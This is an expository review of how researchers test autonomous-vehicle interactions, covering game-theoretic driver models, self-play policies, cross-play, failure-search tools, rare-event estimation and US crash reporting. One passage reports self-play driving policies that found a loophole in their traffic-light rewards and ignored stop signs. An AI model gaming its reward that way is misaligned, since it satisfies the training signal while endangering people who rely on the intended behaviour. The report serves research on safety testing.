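Without a shared protocol, a car has to predict what the others will do. Tian, Li and colleagues built level-k driver models for junctions without signals in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019).

A level-0 car plans as if all other vehicles were stationary. This makes it aggressive, because a car approaching from the side isn't in the way yet. A level-1 car expects the others to be level 0, so it yields, while a level-2 car expects the others to yield, so it goes. Every quarter of a second, each car compares sequences drawn from six possible actions over the next second and takes the first action of the best sequence. Collisions carry by far the largest penalty.

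| | Meets level 1 | Meets level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | both yield and may deadlock | level 2 goes first |
| **Level 2** | level 2 goes first | both go and may collide |

Tian and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of levels, junction type and number of cars. They counted a simulation as a success if the tested car neither collided nor got stuck. The success rate fell as they added cars. It was lowest when a level-2 car met only other level-2 cars. Among junction types, roundabouts had the highest success rate.

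Encounters within a fleet that runs one program at one fixed level always fall on the table's diagonal, where the failures are. If one company's cars were assertive and another's were cautious, they would fail less often when they met, although the cautious company's passengers would always wait.

Tian and colleagues also tested a car that compares another vehicle's actions with what level-1 and level-2 cars would have done, and adapts. They sent it through a model of a Los Angeles neighbourhood with four junctions. Its collision and deadlock rates depended less on the surrounding traffic than those of fixed-level cars did, but it still failed in some runs. In one, it and a level-1 car both yielded at a roundabout. The adaptive car eventually moved, but too late to meet the 300-second limit, so the run counted as a deadlock.

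A simpler car in the same study yields to any vehicle on a crossing path within a set distance. Changing that distance can turn collisions into deadlocks. Tian and colleagues tried a range of distances among 15 other cars, with 2,000 runs for each, and scored a collision as twice as bad as a deadlock.

| Yielding distance | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 metres | good among cautious cars, many collisions among aggressive or mixed ones |
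| 7.5 to 11 metres | worst in all traffic |
| 11.5 to 13 metres | good in all traffic |
| above 13 metres | many deadlocks |

The middle range did worst because the car was neither clearly assertive nor clearly timid. With the distance set at 14 metres, adding traffic first raised the collision rate and then lowered it, while the deadlock rate kept rising. In the densest traffic the car yielded almost constantly, so a developer who looked only at collisions would have wrongly concluded that it coped well with crowded streets.

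Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, describe an earlier model in which each car could only stop or go, and used a payoff table to choose. With six cars, almost half of the runs deadlocked. Li and colleagues attribute the deadlocks to the limited choice and to payoffs that ignored how vehicles move.

Li and colleagues' own model adds right of way. In each pair, the car nearer the junction leads. If neither is nearer, the car on the right leads, and if that doesn't settle it, a car going straight leads one that is turning. The following car picks the action with the best worst case, and the leader plans its own action expecting this. With several cars, each does this for every pair it belongs to and guards against the least favourable result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that four cars arriving together may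 still deadlock.

### Cars that learned by driving with copies of themselves

Researchers write the rules that protocol cars follow and the reasoning that level-k cars use. Since 2025, much of the research has moved to policies that learn by *self-play*, or training or testing a driving policy against copies of itself. The policy starts by acting at random and improves along with its copies.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in GPUDrive, a fast simulator based on Waymo's recordings. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, with a penalty of 0.75 for touching another vehicle or leaving the road. The policy was a small network with about 50,000 parameters and no memory, so its decisions couldn't depend on how long another car had been waiting. After a day of training on one graphics processor, copies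 of the policy drove together through 10,000 scenes that weren't used in training.

| Result within nine seconds | Share of cars |
|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.81% |
| Touched another vehicle or object | 0.44% |
| Left the road or touched its edge | 0.31% |
| None of these | 0.14% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because cars kept driving after contact, so some that had crashed still reached their goals. The share of cars that arrived without touching anything or leaving the road must be between 99.1% and 99.4%.

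A collision rate of 0.44% per nine seconds was a large improvement on models that imitate recorded driving. In the 2024 edition of a Waymo simulation contest, the top two entries produced collisions in 5% to 6% of scenes. But at 0.44%, a car still collides about once every 34 minutes, or every 17 kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. The 2025 paper cites a human rate in San Francisco of one crash per 24,800 kilometres. The simulated rates are so much higher that they reflect the limits of a research program more than those of a robotaxi.

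In the 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Some learned from self-play alone. Others also received a penalty for straying too far from a model of human driving built from as little as ten minutes of recordings. The comparison includes SMART, a program that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of human driving.

| Training | Contact among copies | Contact with replayed humans | At-fault contact with replayed humans |
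|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play and 30 hours of human driving | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| SMART | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault contact by two-thirds. The policy trained by self-play alone rushed through narrow gaps, and 23% of its at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for a policy trained with human data.

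SMART had the opposite problem. It was at fault in only 1.6% of replay runs, but when it drove among copies of itself, they touched something in 6.1% of cases. This may be partly because SMART never trained with partners that responded to it. To check this, Cornelisse and colleagues trained other policies directly against replayed humans. Those policies were at fault in 0.2% to 0.3% of replay runs, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of runs with their own copies. A robotaxi that has learned only from human traffic could have the same weakness when it meets another robotaxi.

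Policies trained through self-play don't automatically learn traffic law. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on the map of a real city where they hope to deploy them. The policies found a loophole in the rewards at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. If every car in training ignores stop signs and the cars still avoid each other, nothing in the simulation corrects the habit, which becomes dangerous when they meet a car that relies on others to stop.

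### Why copies can get along better than strangers

Suppose two companies each train a driving policy against copies of itself on the same narrow street. Company A's cars learn to let the northbound car go first, and Company B's learn to let the southbound car go first. Both habits earn the same reward, so chance early in training decides between them. Each company sees perfect results in its own simulator. But when A's northbound car meets B's southbound car, both go, and when the directions are reversed, both wait.

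Testing separately developed driving policies against each other, known as *cross-play*, would reveal this at once. Real habits would conflict less often and less obviously. For example, one company's cars may slow down to give way, while another's slow down to look before going. Cornelisse and colleagues note that self-play has produced such private conventions in the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy and simplified traffic games.

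In the invented example below, each company's cars succeed in 99.9% of encounters with each other but only 97% of encounters with the other company's cars. Company A has 90% of the city's robotaxis, and all the robotaxis meet at random.

| Pairing | Encounters | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 8,100 | 99.9% | 8.1 |
| A with B | 1,800 | 97% | 54 |
| B with B | 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 |
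| **All** | **10,000** | **99.4%** | **62.2** |

Based on self-play tests, both companies would expect 10 failures in 10,000 encounters. The city has 62, and 87% of them occur when cars from different companies meet, which neither company tested. If the fleets were the same size, half of all encounters would be mixed and the failure rate would be about 1.6%, more than 15 times the rate either company measured.

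Company A's cars fail in 0.4% of their encounters with other robotaxis and Company B's in 2.7%, only because B's cars mostly meet A's. Complaints per car would make Company B, the newcomer, look about seven times worse, although both companies' cars are equally at fault.

A gap this large would take few runs to find. If 3% of cross-play runs fail, 100 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A million more runs of self-play would only make each company more certain of its own 99.9% figure.

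### What cross-play tests have measured

Cross-play can produce better results than self-play, as it did when Tian and colleagues mixed cautious and aggressive cars. Distelzweig and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, putting five planners into eight kinds of traffic. They used 1,000 scenes with many interactions and another 1,000 chosen at random. In each run, the tested planner drove one car and a traffic model controlled the others.

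They score each run from 0 to 100. A run scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and on how well the car keeps to its lane. Because no run can score more than 100, the percentage of runs that succeeded is at least as high as the average score. The table shows some of the results for the scenes with many interactions.

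| Tested planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 34.9 | 21.5 | 37.7 |
| PDM and self-play combined | 59.4 | 48.5 | 64.0 | 47.6 | 41.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they trained with. The self-play policy lost 22% of its score when the traffic changed from copies of itself to IDM cars. But PDM and SMART each lost about 17% from the same change, although neither had trained with those copies. IDM traffic was therefore harder for all three, which makes the 22% drop weaker evidence of overfitting than it first appears.

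The more persuasive pattern is that each learned planner did best in the kind of traffic it had trained on. The self-play policy scored highest when driving among its own copies, and SMART scored highest among replayed humans, whose driving it had learned to imitate. Both results also hold in the randomly chosen scenes.

The combined planner may be a partial remedy. It uses PDM's rules when they offer an acceptable move. When they don't, it takes the self-play policy's top-ranked moves, projects each of them one second ahead and picks the one with the highest score. In traffic made up of copies of the self-play policy, the combined planner did about as well as the policy alone, and it did better in the other four kinds of traffic in the table. A check that doesn't assume the other car drives the same way seems to help most when the other car drives differently.

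All the planners also did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. Cautious cars may have stayed in the way longer, which would fit the idea that too much yielding blocks a street. But the aggressive and cautious drivers were one self-play network with different settings, so they may have behaved alike in other ways. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow, a large self-play system, also gets most of its variety from settings inside a shared network. Traffic of this kind can vary a lot in aggressiveness and still be a poor substitute for another company's software.

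If two companies both use human data to keep their policies close to human driving, their cars' habits may match more often, even if the companies never exchange code. This remains a conjecture, because the 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues tested its policies with copies of themselves, replayed human drivers and IDM cars, but not with another company's self-play policy.

### What happens to a crashed car

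The results in aggressive traffic may also be due to the simulator's rules. In Distelzweig and colleagues' simulator, a car disappears when it reaches its goal, leaves the road or collides. Aggressive cars that finish early or hit each other therefore leave the tested car with less traffic.

To see how much this choice can matter, suppose the first two cars touch in ten of 1,000 three-car runs, with the third car close behind.

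| After contact, the two cars | Cars in contact | Cars that reach the goal | Cars stuck behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| disappear | 20 | 2,980 | 0 |
| stay where they are | 20 | 2,970 | 10 |
| drive on | 20 | 3,000 | 0 |

The driving is identical up to the moment of contact, yet the share of cars that reach their goals varies from 99% to 100%. If the third car couldn't stop in time, leaving the crashed cars in place would also add collisions. Dresner and Stone left them there, which is how one failure led to a pile-up of 90 cars. At the six-lane junction without safety measures, cars were still crashing when the 60 seconds ended, so the true average is higher than 90.9.

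Removing simulated cars when they reach their goals can hide deadlocks. If a car's goal is its final position in a nine-second recording, that goal may be in the middle of a junction. The car disappears when it gets there, and the car facing it drives through the empty space. On a real road, the two might have blocked each other.

The nine-second limit also makes deadlocks harder to detect. A detector that waits for five seconds of standstill has only four seconds left for everything else, and many real standoffs last much longer. In the 2025 GPUDrive results, any deadlocked cars that hadn't touched anything would be among the 0.14% with no other result. That figure isn't an upper bound for streets in general. Every scene comes from a recording in which the road users reached their final positions within nine seconds, so real standoffs would hardly ever appear as starting points.

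The choice of scenes can change the rates as much as the software does. In 2026, when Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate of their policies that used human data rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Neither rate would predict collisions in a city with a different mix of scenes.

### Running the complete software

All these studies leave out perception by giving the driving program an exact list of nearby objects, whereas a real car may miss the other car or place it half a metre off. Some tools run more complete driving software in several simulated cars at once. DoppelTest uses Baidu's open-source Apollo system, and STCLocker, which looks for deadlocks, has used Roach and OpenCDA. Both tools steer their simulations towards failures, so the share of their runs that fail doesn't estimate how likely failure is in ordinary driving.

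Complete software also runs much more slowly. If it runs in real time, simulating 30,000 encounters of 30 seconds each takes more than ten days on one machine, compared with 46 seconds for the simplified cars. A hundred machines would cut this to about two and a half hours. A collision bound that requires 30 million encounters would still take them more than three months, and the software would probably have changed by then.

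The step-by-step loop needs only a program that takes in observations and returns actions, so two rival companies could each supply a sealed copy without revealing their code. The simulator would have to produce convincing input for both sets of sensors at the same moment, such as camera images for a Tesla and laser readings for a Waymo. Public research doesn't appear to include such a test, so the 97% in the two-company example can't be checked against a measured figure for any pair of robotaxi companies.

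## Searching for rare failures and turning them into probabilities

Suppose two rival companies did supply sealed copies of their software, and their cars would crash in 1 of every million encounters. If a researcher simulates *n* ordinary encounters with crash probability *p*, the estimate of *p* has a relative error of about 1/√(*np*). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs. Nearly all of those runs end without a crash, and each adds very little information.

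The simplified simulator that computes 390,000 steps a second would finish 100 million runs in under two days. More complete driving software is far slower. STCLocker, a tool by Cheng and colleagues for finding deadlocks, took about 71 seconds per scenario, so the same number of runs would take one machine more than 200 years. Researchers can instead search for failures directly, which exposes faults quickly but gives no probability, or use methods such as importance sampling to estimate the probability.

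### How a search closes in on a deadlock

STCLocker starts with a pool of scenarios called seeds. Each one fixes where every automated car starts, where it is going and when it sets off. The tool then repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. It picks a seed, changes it and runs the new scenario in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.
2. Its detector checks the recording for a closed circle of waiting cars. If there is one, the tool saves the scenario as a failure.
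3. If there isn't, the tool scores how strongly the cars competed for the same space at the same time. A scenario that scores better than its parent joins the pool.

The score has two equally weighted halves, and lower is better. The spatial half depends on how many times the cars' paths cross, excluding cars that follow each other in a lane. The temporal half adds the gap between two cars' arrival times at a crossing point to their speeds there. If car A arrives after 6 seconds at 2 metres per second and car B after 9 seconds at 4 metres per second, the sum is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. Adding seconds to metres per second makes no physical sense, but the tool uses the sum only for ranking, and a low sum picks out slow cars that arrive close together, which are good candidates for a deadlock.

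The tool first tries changing the timing. In this example it splits the three-second gap, so that A sets off 1.5 seconds later and B 1.5 seconds earlier, if B's start time allows it. If the speeds stayed the same, the sum would fall from 9 to 6. If no paths cross, the tool changes the routes instead. It may also change them when paths do cross, and is more likely to do so when the score is worse. To change the routes, it tries several random new cars on the map and adds the one whose planned route crosses the others most. A scene can hold about six cars, so the tool removes some first if the scene is full.

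### What STCLocker found

Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems, Roach and OpenCDA, on a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a highway merge. They ran each test five times, for two hours each time. For comparison, they generated scenarios at random and adapted the search from DoppelTest, an earlier tool, to CARLA. The table gives the average number of scenarios the detector flagged as deadlocks and, in brackets, the number human reviewers confirmed.

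| Method | Roach | OpenCDA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 7.6 (5.4) | 38.0 (21.8) | 45.6 (27.2) |
| DoppelTest's search | 6.2 (5.0) | 52.6 (29.2) | 58.8 (34.2) |
| STCLocker | 65.4 (46.4) | 122.8 (48.2) | 188.2 (94.6) |

STCLocker's total is 3.2 times that of the best baseline, or 2.8 times if only confirmed deadlocks are counted. The paper's abstract gives an average ratio of 3.39 without explaining the calculation.

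DoppelTest's search was slightly worse than random scenarios at finding deadlocks with Roach. Its score rewards near misses and broken traffic rules, which evidently don't lead to many deadlocks. STCLocker's results depended heavily on its own score. When Cheng and colleagues replaced that score with random choices but kept the same kinds of changes, the number of deadlocks found with Roach fell from 65.4 to 18.8. Start times mattered more than routes, since the number fell to 37.4 without changes to start times and to 46.4 without changes to routes.

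OpenCDA's cars communicate with each other, yet the detector flagged almost twice as many deadlocks for them as for Roach. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's coordination rules are sensitive to the order in which the cars decide. In one highway merge, a car slowed down to join a convoy, the convoy's leader slowed down to avoid it, and both stopped.

These results don't show that communication causes deadlocks. Under STCLocker, the two systems have nearly equal confirmed counts, at 48.2 and 46.4. OpenCDA had about four times as many confirmed deadlocks in random scenarios, but the two systems differ in almost everything, not just in whether the cars communicate. Isolating the effect of communication would require running OpenCDA with it on and then off, and Cheng and colleagues report no such test.

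Under STCLocker, both systems had the fewest flagged deadlocks at the roundabout. Cheng and colleagues think this is because both systems handle roundabouts so poorly that the cars run into other problems before they can deadlock.

### The same program in every car

In many simulated tests the other vehicles are crude obstacles, so a crash may not indicate a bug in the software under test. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with DoppelTest, which runs a copy of Baidu's Apollo system in every car. Each copy receives the exact positions of the others in place of sensor data. The reasoning is that if two of these cars collide, at least one copy must have made a mistake, so Apollo has a bug. If the cars ran software from two companies, the same reasoning would show only that at least one of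 the two programs was at fault.

DoppelTest uses a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of promising scenarios, for example by moving a car from one scenario into another. It favours scenarios where cars come close to each other, have crossing routes, make many different decisions or break rules. Huai and colleagues ran it for 240 hours on a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, and found 165 scenarios with violations. They checked these by hand and attributed 123 to Apollo. In the other 42, a simulated pedestrian had walked into a slow car that had the right of way.

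The baseline put a single Apollo car among obstacles that moved at constant speed and ignored everything around them. In the same 240 hours, this produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions, none of which were Apollo's fault. In 1,097 of them, an obstacle drove into the back of the Apollo car. The baseline still produced more collisions than the other method, so raw collision count is a poor way to compare the two.

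One of DoppelTest's crashes involved three cars running copies of the same driving program. The first car was standing in its lane, and the second pulled into the oncoming lane to pass it. The second then stopped on the centre line to yield to the third, which was coming towards it with the right of way. The third car treated the second as a stationary obstacle and tried to go round it, but the first car was in the way, so the third stopped too. The second car then started moving back into its own lane and hit the first, which had meanwhile set off at 10 metres per second. If all three had stayed where they were, DoppelTest would have recorded nothing, because it checks for collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations and routing failures, but not for deadlocks.

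### Why the number of failures is not a probability

A search is designed to produce encounters in different proportions than real streets do. STCLocker, for example, shifts start times until cars arrive together and builds new scenarios from the ones that came closest to a deadlock.

STCLocker's results show how large the distortion can be. It tried about 400 scenarios per system, if each two-hour run covered one road layout, as the total computing time suggests.

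| Share of scenarios flagged | Roach | OpenCDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | about 1.5% | about 7.5% |
| STCLocker | about 16% | about 30% |

Both rows use the same software and simulator, so the difference comes from the choice of scenarios. Even the upper row doesn't represent real traffic, because its cars start at random points around a junction and have random destinations.

Near-duplicates inflate the count further. A small change to a scenario that nearly failed will often produce a failure, and another small change may produce the same failure again. The 123 violations that Huai and colleagues attributed to Apollo came from only eight types of bug:

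| Type of bug | Violations |
|---|---|
| Late reaction when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 33 |
| Not recognising a slow-moving road user | 19 |
| Wrong prediction of another's path | 12 |
| Unsafe use of the oncoming lane | 9 |
| Ignoring a red light | 5 |
| Improper overtaking at a junction | 2 |
| No route found | 2 |

The search may find the first type 20 times as often as improper overtaking just because it is easier to reach, so it isn't necessarily 20 times as likely on the road. Merging duplicates gives engineers a better list of bugs, but it doesn't produce a probability either, because a situation that occurs often on the road should count many times.

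A scenario that fails once may pass on the next run, because the parts of a driving system don't always run in exactly the same order or at the same speed. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this variation by extracting a test of the planning software alone. This test detects the same 658 collisions every time and cuts the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%, which helps engineers fix bugs. To estimate a probability, however, researchers need to run the full scenario many times with its natural variation, to learn whether it ends in a crash nearly always or one time in fifty.

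A search can still prove that a failure is possible, and Baidu's developers accepted a fix for one of the eight bug types. A search that finds no failures doesn't rule them out, because it may have missed the scenarios that cause them.

### Weighting each run

*Importance sampling* also concentrates on dangerous situations, but the researcher records how much more often each one appears in the simulation than on the street. The estimate is

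*p* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *A*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the situation in run *i*, and *A* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. *P* is the probability of that situation on real streets, and *q* is its probability in the simulation. The ratio *P*/*q* is the weight of the run. If a situation is 10,000 times as likely in the simulation as on the street, each simulated crash in it counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

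In an example with invented numbers, 1 in 10,000 encounters of one pairing has a conflict-prone start, such as a near-tie on a street with a blocked view. Of these encounters, 1% end in a crash, and no others do. The researcher simulates 10,000 conflict-prone starts and sees about 100 crashes, a raw crash rate of 1%. Multiplying that rate by the weight of 1/10,000 gives an overall crash rate of 1 in a million encounters. The relative error is about 10%, which would take 100 million ordinary runs to match.

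The calculation treats the 1-in-10,000 share as known. If conflict-prone starts were twice as common, the true crash probability would be twice the estimate, and more simulation would not reveal the error. The share has to be measured on real streets. Estimating it to within 10% would take about 100 conflict-prone starts, and so about a million recorded encounters, a hundred times fewer than 100 million.

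### Crashes outside the targeted set

The other assumption was that all crashes begin with a conflict-prone start. Suppose only half do, and the rest happen in encounters that looked harmless at the start, for instance when one car fails to detect the other in low sun. The true probability is then 2 in a million, but the 10,000 targeted runs still give an estimate of 1 in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. More targeted runs would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

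The estimate is right on average only if *q* is above zero wherever a crash can happen. As a precaution, researchers often mix in ordinary encounters. If they add 10,000, the total is 20,000 runs. Crashes from ordinary starts occur about once in a million encounters, so there is a 99% chance that none will turn up and the estimate will stay at 1 in a million. If one does turn up, it has a weight of about 2, because only half the runs were ordinary. It then adds 2/20,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 101 in a million.

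The average over many such studies is correct, but nearly every individual study would report half the true figure. Proof that the method is unbiased therefore doesn't ensure that a single study's estimate is accurate. The researcher also needs a reason to think that the targeted set contains most of the danger. Searches such as STCLocker and DoppelTest can help by finding failures that nobody had thought to include.

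### Reaching a crash in stages

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose two cars come within two metres of each other while both are moving in 1 in 100 encounters, come within half a metre in 1 in 100 of those, and collide in 1 in 100 of those. Multiplying these gives a collision probability of 1 in a million per encounter.

The researcher runs 10,000 encounters and, in the 100 or so where the cars come within two metres of each other, saves the simulator's state at that moment. Restarting each saved state 100 times gives another 10,000 runs, of which about 100 come within half a metre. A third round, restarted from those, gives about 100 contacts. This takes 30,000 runs, whereas running every encounter from the start would take about 100 million to produce as many contacts. The relative error would be about 17% if the restarted runs were independent.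 In practice it is somewhat larger, because runs restarted from the same state share the same beginning.

The restarted runs must be able to turn out differently, so the simulation needs some randomness, such as errors in the cars' measurements. The steps must also be stages that an encounter passes through before it fails. Distance works for collisions, and for deadlocks a researcher could use how long both cars have been waiting. The first 10,000 encounters must still resemble those on real streets.

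Subset simulation, a related method, varies the starting situation in stages instead of restarting runs halfway. *From Research to Practice*, a May 2026 review of testing methods with practitioners from one car maker, describes a version that learns from recordings of cars following one another. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but situations with many variables remain a problem.

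### Accelerated tests on a simulated highway

Importance sampling has a similar weakness. If a researcher changes how every nearby car behaves in every second, the weight of a run is the product of hundreds of ratios, and a few runs with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by changing very little of the cars' behavior.

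The researchers tested one automated car at a time in simulated highway traffic. The surrounding cars chose their actions at random, with probabilities taken from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Once per simulated second, a program took each action a surrounding car could make and multiplied the probability that a human would do it by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The tested car's software was a black box, so a simple stand-in model estimated the chance of a crash. The program added up the results for each surrounding car and made only the car with the highest total more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drove normally. It adjusted less than 2% of the actions near the tested car.

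Each test covered 400 metres. The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Tested car | Ordinary traffic | Adjusted traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed rules | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

The speed-ups are less certain than they look. When Feng and colleagues repeated the adjusted tests ten times with different settings, the average speed-up ranged from 240 to 390 times for the first car and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the second. The speed-up evidently depends on the car and on how well the stand-in model imitates it.

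In the adjusted traffic, the second car crashed 0.046 times per test, or about once every 22 tests. After weighting, the rate matched the car's rate in ordinary traffic, which was one crash per 1.54 million miles, or about one in 6 million tests. Without the weights, the estimated crash rate would have been nearly 300,000 times too high.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the same group trained the surrounding cars to pick the dangerous moments themselves, and removed uneventful moments from the training data. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's own news outlet, describes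 much cheaper testing as the main benefit, because a test car meets more rare events in less time.

### When the other car is automated too

These methods don't carry over directly to two robotaxis. In the 2021 study, the researchers could make a surrounding car swerve more often because human drivers sometimes swerve, and the recordings show how often. A Zoox's behavior is determined by its program, so if researchers forced it to act differently, they would no longer be testing how those two robotaxis interact. They can only change what neither program controls, such as arrival times, parked cars, other traffic and sensor errors.

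Little has been published on this. Of the 17 studies that *From Research to Practice* analysed, only STCLocker starts from a scene with several automated cars, and it doesn't weight its results. The review looked mainly for methods that suit end-to-end systems, so it may have missed others.

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to sort encounters into groups and simulate each group separately. Suppose a search has shown that two companies' cars tend to deadlock on one-lane streets when they arrive close together. The researcher could then group encounters by the gap between arrival times and run 10,000 new simulations per group.

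| Arrival gap | Share of real encounters | Deadlocks in 10,000 runs | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 seconds | 2% | 300 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 to 2 seconds | 8% | 20 | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| Over 2 seconds | 90% | 1 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| **All** | **100%** | **321** | **8.5 in 10,000** |

The raw deadlock rate is 107 in 10,000 (321 deadlocks in 30,000 runs), more than twelve times the weighted rate. Estimating the rate requires new runs, drawn at random within each group, because the search selected scenarios that were close to failure.

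Most of the uncertainty comes from the group with only one deadlock in 10,000 runs. The true rate in that group could be as high as 4.7 in 10,000. Because the group makes up 90% of encounters, it could contribute 4.3 deadlocks per 10,000 encounters to the overall rate instead of 0.9. The next batch of simulations should therefore go to this group, even though its encounters look harmless. The same runs would also give the collision probability, but the gaps where cars tend to deadlock may not be those where they tend to collide, so a different grouping might suit collisions better.

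### What testers at a car maker want

All of this depends on companies caring enough about deadlocks to test for them. In *From Research to Practice*, practitioners gave deadlocks low priority at a workshop where 21 of them commented on the 17 methods. The only formal ratings came from five practitioners, who scored 12 open questions about testing, none of which mentions deadlock. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, were how testing must change for end-to-end systems and how to argue that testing is complete. The credibility of simulation scored 4.2, and the reuse of safety evidence after software updates scored 3.8.

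The practitioners doubted that some of the generated scenarios could happen on a road, and found several methods too complicated to fit into their existing tools. Many of their test scenarios are recordings that they can't freely modify, which would rule out STCLocker's approach of shifting start times and adding cars until some get stuck.

They did think deadlocks might matter more where many automated vehicles drive together, as Waymo's already do. A company that sells cars to individual owners may not face that situation for years, so the low priority it gives deadlocks is a poor guide to what a robotaxi operator needs.

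## Measuring encounters on public roads and checking the simulator

Researchers need data from real roads to turn simulated failures into a probability and to check whether simulated cars fail as often as real ones. For the probability, they need figures such as the share of real encounters in which two cars arrive within half a second of each other. But agencies and companies keep road records mainly to find safety defects and to compare robotaxis with human drivers, and those records contain very little about meetings between two automated cars.

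### Federal crash reports

The main American source is the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Since 2021 the order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

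The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Two robotaxis that block each other for an hour without touching therefore produce no report. The company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a struck pedestrian or cyclist. It reports other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. When one robotaxi scrapes another, at least one of them has struck the other, so even light damage should lead to a report.

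Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated car, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. A fall in reports after that date may reflect the new rules rather than better driving.

The public data don't reliably show whether a person or an automated system was driving the other vehicle. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data fields from just before the current form took effect, includes a passenger car, an SUV, a bus and an animal among the choices for what the car hit, but not another automated car. The written narratives may not help either. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from January 2026, in which a vehicle changed lanes into the side of a Waymo travelling at 23 mph in Tempe, Arizona. The narrative describes that vehicle as "a passenger car", and NHTSA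 has removed the street names.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the narrative confidential, which can make it impossible to work out the pairing. They don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for either.

Searching for crashes that two companies reported, which NHTSA links with a shared incident number, is an unreliable way to find collisions between self-driving cars. In the older data, the search would mostly find duplicates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reduced 1,692 records from 2021–2024 to 977 separate incidents. Many of the extra records came from two firms responsible for the same car, such as General Motors and its Cruise unit. In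 the newer data, the search could miss collisions between self-driving cars, because NHTSA now generally wants one report per crash unless a second company has different information.

### Has one driverless car hit another?

According to Waymo, two of its cars have collided at least once, but only because a speeding truck pushed one, which was stopped, into the other in Phoenix in November 2026. That collision isn't evidence of how robotaxis settle who goes first.

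A better candidate is the standoff in San Francisco's North Beach on 6 December 2025, in which two of three Waymos appeared to have hit each other. The evidence for contact in ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) is a TikTok video. James Conrad, writing for the website Broke-Ass Stuart, says the standoff happened at the corner of Kearny and Vallejo Streets. One Waymo was pointing uphill, and another was stuck partway through a three-point turn until a worker directed it to back out.

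This contact is unconfirmed, and in a phone video a gap of a few centimetres can look like a touch. If the cars touched and any damage resulted, Waymo should have reported it to NHTSA. But the public file gives only the month and the city, so an analyst would have to recognise the event from the narrative in the report.

No one appears to have published a total of collisions between two driverless cars. Counting news reports can't produce one, because reporters mostly hear about crashes that hurt someone or that somebody filmed.

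### Other official and company records

Teoh and colleagues note that since 2014 California has required companies testing automated cars to report crashes with any amount of property damage. This rule covers lighter contacts than the federal rules do, but because it applies to testing, it may not cover every car in paid service. The state's disengagement reports cover cars under testing permits but not cars in commercial service.

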